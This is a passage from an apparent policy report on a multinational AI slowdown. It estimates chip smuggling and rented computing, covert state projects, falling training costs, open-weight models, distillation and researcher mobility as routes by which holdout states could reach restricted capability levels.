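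These amounts are small. At the Supermicro price, the later shipment held about 700 H100-equivalents, and the gap in the trade records averaged about 130 times that shipment's value each year. Malaysia may be willing to help but lack the means. The Republican senator in Free Malaysia Today's report asked the Trump administration to help Malaysia's government stop the smuggling.

### Renting chips in another country

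A developer that cannot import chips can rent them in a foreign data centre, sending its data and instructions there and getting back the finished model. Epoch AI leaves rented computing out of its figure of 660,000 because American rules generally allowed such rentals. Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence to buy such chips abroad, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes, but they could still rent chips owned by others.

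According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, and planned to take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports.

There is no public count of how much computing Chinese companies rent, but Rhodium Group's forecast for 2027 gives a rough idea: strict enforcement would double the American compute advantage. If American compute stayed the same, enforcement would have to remove about half the computing that Chinese companies could otherwise use, whether smuggled, rented or bought under lax rules.

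The American licensing rule for rented computing, in force since November 19, 2026, covers customers based in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China. It applies only when a data centre provides them with a significant amount of computing. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together toward the threshold.

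The threshold is low compared with the reference run, which would take 760 H100s more than 50 years. But those chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, and could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in 38 days. A slowdown with a cap that low would have to track much smaller customers than the American rule does.

The rule is a licensing system, not an outright ban on rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides each application on its merits and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres must identify their customers and those customers' owners. These checks would be useful in a slowdown if they covered every large customer, not only those with ties to embargoed countries.

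Enforcing the rental rule depends on other governments. American officials need permission to inspect a data centre's customer records in Malaysia, for example. Washington can cut off chip sales to an owner who breaks the rule, but it must first learn of the breach, and local regulators, police and company registrars are best placed to find it. Because the rule applies everywhere, the United States needs help from the Gulf states, India, Japan and the European hosts, as well as from Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries on the bureau's list of diversion risks.

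Singapore has responded cautiously. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the government said it does not condone companies using links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said Singapore and the United States would keep in touch about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations. Neither statement commits Singapore to enforcing the American rule within its borders.

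The rule could end Southeast Asia's data centre boom, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) expect it to harm the region's reputation and slow its AI plans. Malaysia's permit system covers chips that leave or pass through the country, so a customer abroad doesn't need one of these permits to rent chips that stay in Malaysia.

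### What a state could hide after signing

A government could also sign an agreement and keep some chips back for a covert AI project that breaks it. The AI Futures Project estimated the size of such a project in a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario of an American-Chinese agreement. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins, and that China is competent at hiding chips and the United States at looking for them. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The AI Futures Project puts an 80% probability on that range.

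Discussions of the scenario often mention two other figures, which describe different things. One is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the middle estimate before any allowance for detection. The other is 500,000, the size of the covert project in one branch of the story. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so these figures are about 0.75% and 0.25% of the total, both inside the range.

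Those numbers seem huge by today's standards because the scenario has ten times as many chips as Epoch AI counted in May 2026. The table applies the same percentages to both totals.

| Share hidden | Of 20 million (May 2026) | Time for the reference run | Of 200 million (scenario, 2029) | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2 years | 200,000 | 10 weeks |
| 0.25% | 50,000 | 9½ months | 500,000 | 4 weeks |
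| 0.75% | 150,000 | 14 weeks | 1.5 million | 10 days |
| 1.4% | 280,000 | 7 weeks | 2.8 million | 5 days |

If an agreement had begun in May 2026, a covert project would have had, under the middle estimate, almost exactly enough chips to complete the reference run in a hundred days. By 2029, even the low end of the range would be enough to finish the run in ten weeks. The same percentage of hidden chips becomes more dangerous as the world's stock grows, unless the agreement also permits larger models.

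The AI Futures Project may be too optimistic about how many existing chips inspectors could trace. *Introducing Plan A* puts the share at 98.5%, on the grounds that most chips are in enormous data centres and that inspectors could find the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. But Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China by 2025 is more than 3% of the 20 million chips counted the following May, over twice the 1.5% that would go untraced.

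The comparison is somewhat unfair because smuggled chips need not stay hidden. If China signed an agreement, its government would have to declare all chips in Chinese data centres, including smuggled ones, and its customs records could help inspectors find them. Megaspeed is the more troubling precedent, because Nvidia's inventory of that single company's sites found 50,000 fewer chips than expected. The missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.55% of the May 2026 total, which is more than twice the covert project's share in the scenario.

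The assumption of a one-year head start could also be wrong. Governments might spend much longer than a year publicly negotiating an agreement, and anyone who wanted to prepare for it could use that time. Chinese firms needed only a few months to stockpile foreign memory before the controls of December 2024.

### How much leakage a slowdown could tolerate

Leakage is tolerable if no developer outside the restrictions can use the escaped compute to pass the restricted level before the slowdown ends. An H100-equivalent at 40% utilisation performs about 3.46×10^19 useful FLOP a day. The largest stock of chips that one developer could safely have is therefore

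L = C / (3.46×10^19 × D)

where C is the training-compute cap in FLOP and D is the length of the slowdown in days. With a cap at the reference run, the limit is about 40,000 H100-equivalents for a one-year slowdown and 8,000 for a five-year one. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it is only about 80 for one year. Better training methods would lower all these limits, because a developer could then reach the same capability with fewer FLOP.

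The limit applies to each developer separately. A slowdown could withstand hundreds of thousands of missing chips spread among small buyers, but not 40,000 under one government's control. If a single holdout collected as many chips as were smuggled in 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, it would have 12 times the one-year limit. Enforcement would have to stop more than nine-tenths of the smuggling to keep that holdout within the limit.

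The AI Futures Project instead judges a covert project by its size relative to everyone else's. In its scenario, legal developers use about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents for AI research, which is 200 times as much as the covert project has. The group expects a covert project that small to progress slowly and very likely be discovered. It also prefers an agreement that restricts new methods but lets legal compute grow, because methods spread to covert projects more easily than chips do.

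This relative standard permits much more leakage, but it has drawbacks. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, compares the growing stock of legal chips to dry tinder, since companies could quickly use them for unrestricted development if the agreement collapsed. A covert project could also use methods that the agreement forbids. In a full halt, the standard would provide no reassurance, because a project with 100,000 hidden chips might be the largest AI project in the world.

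Whether transit states are essential depends on what China does. If China stays out, closing the smuggling routes will not prevent it from having enough compute for the reference run. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025, enough for eight such runs at once. In Gan's model, losing a third of its compute would lengthen China's catch-up time by less than a month. Rented computing would add to China's supply, but the hosts could deny it access if they enforced the American rule.

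If China joins, the transit states matter more. A covert Chinese project would need chips that inspectors did not know about, and a smaller holdout, such as a state with no chip factories, would have few ways to get chips except through transit states. The case for including Malaysia and Singapore is strongest, because the largest known cases involve them and because they have chips for rent or companies that own such chips. Taiwan is also on an alleged route, but it would have to take part in any cut-off of chip supplies anyway. The case for Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil depends mostly on the American government's judgement that they are risky, since Epoch AI's list includes no large diversion attributed to any of them.

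These five states would need to report chip imports and exports, require data centres to identify their large customers, and let inspectors check both. They would not have to restrict AI research, because none is home to a developer near the frontier. A six-month pause could probably begin without them. A pause of a year or more at the level of the reference run would need these checks working in Malaysia and Singapore by the first day, because the chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites amount to nearly three times the limit of 40,000 H100-equivalents.

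## How cheaper training brings more countries into reach

A holdout that starts late needs less compute than the leaders did. Developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, and each improvement lets them reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency. A stock of chips that was too small to reach a given capability when a slowdown began can therefore become large enough later, even if its owner buys no more chips.

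If the gain is the same every year, the compute needed for a fixed capability follows a simple formula:

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

C₀ is the compute needed to reach the restricted level on the day the slowdown begins, t is the number of years since then, and r is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. If r is 3, the same capability takes a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two. A slowdown needs a state's participation once the compute within its reach exceeds C(t), the amount needed after t years.

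The table starts from the reference run and uses r = 3, close to the best-known historical estimate, and a site cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The last column shows when each country's publicly known or licensed chips could finish the run in a hundred days, assuming no country adds to its stock. The bottom row is the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

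| Years into the slowdown | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Cost of the site | Countries that join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | $7 billion | United States, China |
| 1 | 48,000 | $2.4 billion | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| 2 | 16,000 | $800 million | India, Germany |
| 3 | 5,400 | $270 million | Japan |
| 5 | 600 | $30 million | Any state that can buy a modest cluster |
| 8.3 | 16 | $800,000 | Almost any state, company or university |

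The known set therefore grows from two states to four after one year, six after two years and seven after three. If r were 10, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would join within three months, India and Germany within ten months, and Japan after 17 months. At that rate, 16 chips would be enough after about four years.

These counts are minimums because most countries publish little about their chips. South Korea would be added as soon as it received the chips Nvidia has promised. India's inclusion is the least certain because its chips are spread among several companies.

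Given the world's total stock of chips, at most 21 countries outside the United States and China could have enough at the start. At r = 3, this limit rises to 64 after one year and 192 after two, which is about the number of countries in the world, so it no longer excludes any of them. The 32 countries where Oxford researchers found suitable data centres are a better guide to which countries could join without buying chips.

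### How long a holdout should wait

A holdout can sometimes finish a training run sooner by waiting to start it. Suppose the run would take D years on the holdout's chips if it began today, and that this time falls by a factor of r each year. At first, each day of waiting shortens the run by about D × ln r days, so waiting saves time overall if D is greater than 1/ln r. That threshold is about 11 months at r = 3 and five months at r = 10. If D is above it, the holdout finishes soonest by waiting until the run would take that long and then starting.

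This rule gives the smallest stock of chips that could reach the restricted level before a slowdown ends:

| Length of the slowdown | Methods stay the same | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 years | 20,000 | 13,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 years | 8,000 | 490 | 2 or 3 |

Better training methods hardly affect a one-year slowdown at r = 3, because the holdout must start training almost immediately. Over five years, they reduce the chips it needs from a national supercomputer's worth to a cluster that a medium-sized company could afford. The figure of two or three chips holds only if the yearly gain is the same at every scale, which is doubtful, and if the holdout learns of each improvement immediately.

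### What cheaper chips add

Faster chips lower the price of an H100-equivalent but do not change how many a holdout needs, because the unit measures speed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or about 1.4 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5 times a year for computing in general over six decades.

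The two gains multiply. With r = 3 and chips improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. A site for the reference run would cost about $400 million after two years and $5.5 million after five. If chips did not improve, the five-year figure would be $30 million. The cost of training image recognition programs fell at nearly this rate. Training one to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues.

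A halt to chip production would stop chips from improving, and scarcity might make existing ones more expensive. That would hinder a country that still had to buy its chips, but not Germany or Japan, which already have theirs.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The threefold rate goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study of text prediction that analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In its equation, a model's error depends on its number of parameters and the amount of data it learns from, and better methods have the same effect as increasing both. The study found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for its range of two to six times.

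The estimate is useful as history, but its data end in 2023. It also covers only pretraining, not the later training stages that now contribute much of a model's capability.

A newer estimate uses models' scores on many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability and related a model's place on it to its training compute F:

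capability = k · ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Measuring k within three families of Meta's Llama models separates the two, because the members of a family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The estimates were 0.168 for k and a rise in b of 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

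That result depends heavily on k, the yearly rate of progress, which was estimated from just 12 models. One Llama family gives a rate of 4x per year and another gives 20x. The estimates range from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x.

The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls. Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty, took this approach in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). Scher identified the first model to reach each of a range of scores on Artificial Analysis' index, and later models that reached the same score with less compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average of nearly 60. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on earlier studies, is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is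 between two and 200.

Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, has also raised the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho guesses that the gain is about ten times a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% range of two to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower figure of 3.2 times a year, based on how quickly the price of using open-weight models has fallen after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

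| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 9.2 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 | 7.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | 4.0 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 | 3.0 |

### Which rate applies to a holdout

Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure progress at the frontier or progress in catching up to it. Advancing the frontier requires finding new methods, while a developer catching up knows that the goal is possible, can copy published methods, and can use an existing model to help train its own. Training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of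 its training compute.

A holdout in a slowdown is catching up in this sense, because the leaders have already built models at the restricted level and many of them are commercially available. The catch-up rate is therefore the better guide, at least at first.

But Scher's figures are uncertain. The rate for individual scores ranges from about 2x to 30,000x a year. A commenter on the post objected that some of the starting points, such as Grok 3, had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so almost any successor would look like a breakthrough. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another disputed model. The average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter conceded that these models did not drive the result. Two other objections remain. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and newer models do better partly by using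 more compute for each answer, which the training figures don't include.

Even so, the commenter expected the compute needed for a particular score to fall 13-fold over the following year, not far from Scher's 20-fold. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which also suggests a rate well above threefold a year, although Grok 4 was itself inefficient. Tenfold a year is a reasonable middle value for a holdout's first year or two, with threefold as the slow case.

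### Why the decline may slow at smaller scales

The formula uses the same r at every scale, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They undid improvements to a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They judged that other known innovations added less than another factor of ten, for a total gain below 100-fold. The 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold by 2023.

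Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly reports that methods that work without much compute were worth up to 3.5 times the compute, while the most valuable advances depended on scale.

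If this is right, the compute a holdout needs would fall quickly at first and more slowly later. After two years at r = 3, the reference run would still be very large, at about 5.6×10^25 FLOP, while 16 chips running for a hundred days provide only about 5.5×10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency has improved by about 2.2 times a year at around 10^23 FLOP. If that rate applied throughout, Germany would join after 27 months instead of 20, and 16 chips would be enough after 11 years instead of eight.

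Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so their conclusions about larger runs extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency measurements at several scales among the data researchers still lack. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, a pattern that better data explains more easily than scale does.

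The early steps are therefore more certain than the late ones. Under almost any of these estimates, anyone planning a two-year slowdown should account for the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Germany. It is much less clear whether a ten-year slowdown would have to address 16-chip clusters. In 2024, Ho and colleagues themselves warned that they had no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones by combining all the modern methods.

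### Whether a slowdown would itself slow the gains

All these rates come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth, more than the passage of time, may account for most of the measured progress, because the same few inventions improve efficiency more in larger runs. If so, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also remove much of the efficiency gain.

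Researchers could still run small experiments, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit on total FLOP set at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer ran on a single machine with eight chips and used about 4×10^19 FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in 28 hours.

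If each of the 36 innovations had contributed equally, losing half of them would reduce r to its square root (from 3 to about 1.7, or from 10 to 3.2) and double the time until any given stock of chips was enough. But their contributions were very unequal, and nobody knows whether the lost half would have included the most valuable ones.

Barnett's count might understate how many innovations a cap would prevent, because it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of testing ideas on larger models. But it might also overstate the number, because researchers who were short of compute would probably use it more carefully and look for ideas that need little compute to test. The effect of a cap may also grow over time, because the compute used per innovation has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s.

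A cap on training alone would therefore probably reduce r without bringing it close to 1. To reduce it further, governments would also have to restrict research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks that any slowdown lasting more than a few months would require some such restrictions.

If the United States and China restricted research, holdouts would also progress more slowly, since those two countries produce most of the methods and models that others learn from. But methods already known would keep spreading for a while. If r were 10 in the first year and 3 after that, Japan would join the countries within reach before the end of the second year, and 16 chips would be enough after just over seven years.

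### Automated research and sudden jumps

AI that can do AI research would raise r. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, research is ten times as fast with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field as with AI that automates only the engineering. If efficiency improved ten times as fast as it does at r = 3, the number of chips needed would fall from 145,000 to 16 in ten months.

AI already seems to be speeding up software work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project added very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But faster coding may not speed up discovery by the same proportion. The same page summarises a report by Phil Trammell, who argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining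 the results.

Compute could also hold back automated researchers. If most gains appear only at large scale, they would need large training runs to find and use those gains, and a slowdown would forbid such runs. Ho therefore leans against a dramatic acceleration, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at about 15%. A gain that large would reduce the reference run to one or two chips.

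The capability level at which a slowdown halts development therefore matters. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few. If the leaders stop before their models can automate research, nobody will have such a model to run. If they stop later, anyone who gets a copy could use very little hardware to look for better methods, and even the higher estimates of r might be too low.

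Progress can also come in jumps. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The first models trained to reason at length before answering brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI. The long-run averages already include jumps like these, so the jumps make the decline less regular but not necessarily faster overall.

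For membership, though, the timing of efficiency gains can matter more than their average rate. A gain as large as the transformer's, equal to 1.8 years of progress at r = 3, would immediately reduce the reference run to about 20,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Germany has in its JUPITER supercomputer. Governments that had planned to approach Germany in the second year would already need its consent. A safer rule is to include, from the first day, every state that could complete the run after a tenfold gain. That lowers the threshold to 14,500 H100-equivalents, which the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Germany all pass.

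### Old capabilities and a frontier that moves on

Cheaper training does not usually let small developers overtake large ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. Large developers benefit from the performance effect too, so by the time a smaller developer can afford last year's best model, the leaders have built a better one.

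That lead gives some protection. If a capability is dangerous, the leaders usually discover it first and have time to prepare before others acquire it. They can also use their stronger models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

A slowdown takes away this protection by design. Pilz and colleagues point out that when performance reaches a ceiling, the leaders stop gaining while everyone else keeps getting closer. They have in mind technical ceilings, such as the one reached by programs that read handwritten digits almost perfectly, but a legal limit would have the same effect. A state that matched the reference run after three years of a slowdown would be level with the leaders and free to go further, whereas in an ordinary race it would still be three years behind.

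The leaders' one remaining advantage would be having many more chips, which would let them run more copies of their models or run them faster. That might be enough for defence in cybersecurity, where many copies can search for flaws at once. It would help less in biology, where attacking may be much easier than defending.

Capability would still rise under a FLOP cap, however, as methods improved. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A fixed cap would therefore slow progress by only about half, unless it also slowed the improvement in methods.

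Member states would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability at one level. A cap of 5×10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 5.6×10^25 after two years at r = 3, and to 2×10^24 after five. Each year, they would also have to inspect smaller clusters in more countries. If members left the cap unchanged, they would stay ahead of most holdouts, but their own models might become the danger the slowdown was supposed to prevent.

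### Phones and home computers

If training kept getting cheaper, developers might manage without AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimated for Plan A that training one frontier model this way would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan. Small chips have little memory and exchange data slowly, so a large group of them is much less useful than their combined speed suggests. The post concludes that not even the Chinese government could organise so many devices in secret.

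Decentralised training, in which chips in different places work together over the internet, is also far behind. The largest successful run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips, not phones. But a run of that size would match today's frontier after a little over six years at r = 3, or after three years at r = 10.

The share of ordinary devices needed would shrink in the same way. After five years at r = 3, it would fall from 5–10% to 0.02–0.04%, or 200,000 to 400,000 of every billion devices. At r = 10, it would fall to 500 to 1,000 of every billion, and a criminal group could plausibly control that many.

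Plan A accounts for growth in the number of devices. If production of consumer hardware were on course to about double, governments could limit it through tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. At present growth rates, that would not happen until the mid-2030s. But at r = 3, better methods would have the same effect as doubling the hardware in less than eight months, so the plan's reassuring estimate depends on its restrictions on new methods.

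The same doubts about scale are even stronger here, since no one has trained anything close to a frontier model on phones. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the traffic that decentralised training produces, if such training became feasible. These measures would need help from every country with many devices, and Barnett acknowledges that a skilled group might still disguise its traffic.

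In the extreme case, a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, and Barnett thinks controlling compute would then probably be infeasible. Under the simple formula, one H100 could match the reference run in a hundred days after about 11 years at r = 3, or five at r = 10. A slowdown would need almost every country's participation well before then, because by the sixth year at r = 3 a state would need only about 200 chips.

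## Models, methods and researchers that cross borders

A holdout can benefit from foreign advances without inventing better training methods itself. It can read published papers, download models whose parameters are public, train its own model on a foreign model's answers, or hire people who know how the leaders work. None of these routes goes through customs, so a slowdown that controls only chips leaves all four open.

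### Published research

Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on it. Frontier companies now reveal much less. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that they rely mainly on trade secrets and avoid disclosing crucial technical details. If nobody leaked the secrets, outsiders would have to learn from developers who do publish, perhaps several months behind the frontier, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). But many of the secrets are small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to guard.

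A paper mainly saves a holdout from having to run experiments itself. Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and finding out which still work takes far more compute. When a company with a large cluster publishes a method that passed the large tests, a holdout can skip those tests. It still needs compute for the training run, though a better method reduces the amount.

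### Models that anyone can download

A holdout that uses an open-weight model also avoids having to do the training run. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall, but the gap is wider for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the top open-weight model on hacking tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

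The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to the lag on new problems, because developers can tune a model to a public test.

A model that trails the frontier by half a year can still develop cyberattacks. In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

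Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. In 2023 the leader was American. SemiAnalysis describes Meta's Llama-2-70B as the first open model to approach the frontier. By July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenAI, Google and France's Mistral also release some open-weight models.

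The table compares three open-weight models with two closed American ones, using Epoch AI's figures. The fifth column shows how many chips would be needed to finish each training run in a hundred days.

| Model | Country and release | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States, July 2025 | Closed | 5×10^26 | 145,000 | 147 |
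| GPT-5 | United States, August 2025 | Closed | 6.6×10^25 | 19,000 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States, August 2025 | Open | 4.9×10^24 | 1,400 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China, December 2025 | Open | 4.2×10^24 | 1,200 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China, January 2026 | Open | 5.8×10^24 | 1,700 | 148 |

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI rates both closed models' compute figures as speculative and the scores' margins of error overlap. The figure for Kimi K2.5 presumably also excludes Moonshot's experiments and the compute behind any foreign model that helped produce its training data.

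Even so, a holdout that could learn from others as Moonshot did might reach the mid-2025 frontier with about 1,700 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what Japan's public AI supercomputer has. A holdout that only wanted to use such a model would need fewer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights have been published. If a slowdown began now, every jurisdiction that stayed out could start with free models four to ten months behind the frontier, but it would need its own research and chips to go further.

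Only a few governments would need to act to stop new open-weight releases, and China's matters most. If the United States halted alone, Chinese companies could keep publishing models for developers in other countries that had not halted to build on, and an American ban on those models would not stop a third country from downloading them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had not imposed such a ban as of October 2026. If China and the United States both stopped publishing, new releases from France's Mistral would add little until they surpassed the Chinese models already in circulation.

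### Training on another model's answers

Distillation can start from a few thousand answers from a stronger model. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B on these examples.

That step needs very little compute. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 2.3×10^19 FLOP. A single H100 could do that in 16 hours, though several chips would have to share the work because the model doesn't fit in one chip's memory.

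AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that distillation can pass on selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied on it too heavily would depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to pass for a busy customer's. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

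In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says it considerably shortens development. Some details look unreliable. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign ran from late 2024 to mid-2025, but the models they list as its sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

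Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July 2026. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in the explanation it gave.

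Recent delays suggest that distillation matters but is not the whole explanation. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source expects the new American rule on rented computing to delay the model further, perhaps beyond the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and credits a new design for its performance.

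In a slowdown, a holdout could learn from the answers of the leaders' models until it neared the restricted level, but those answers would help it much less in going further. Copying has a similar limit in Gan's model.

The companies that run the models can do the most to stop distillation, by closing accounts and altering the models' answers to suspicious customers. The governments that need to act are therefore those with authority over these companies, which today means the United States, with some help from countries where resellers operate. These measures don't work for open-weight models, because a holdout can query its own copy as often as it likes without an account.

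### Researchers who move

Abecassis and colleagues, including Oxford researchers, propose that middle powers build frontier models together and "call home" leading researchers to help. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

That count uses Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning" in October 2025, and it includes researchers who either come from outside the two leading countries or currently work outside them. A Canadian who has spent ten years at a company in San Francisco is therefore among the 87, and in principle all 87 could work in the United States. The count shows where researchers work only for the other 13, who both come from and work in the two leading countries.

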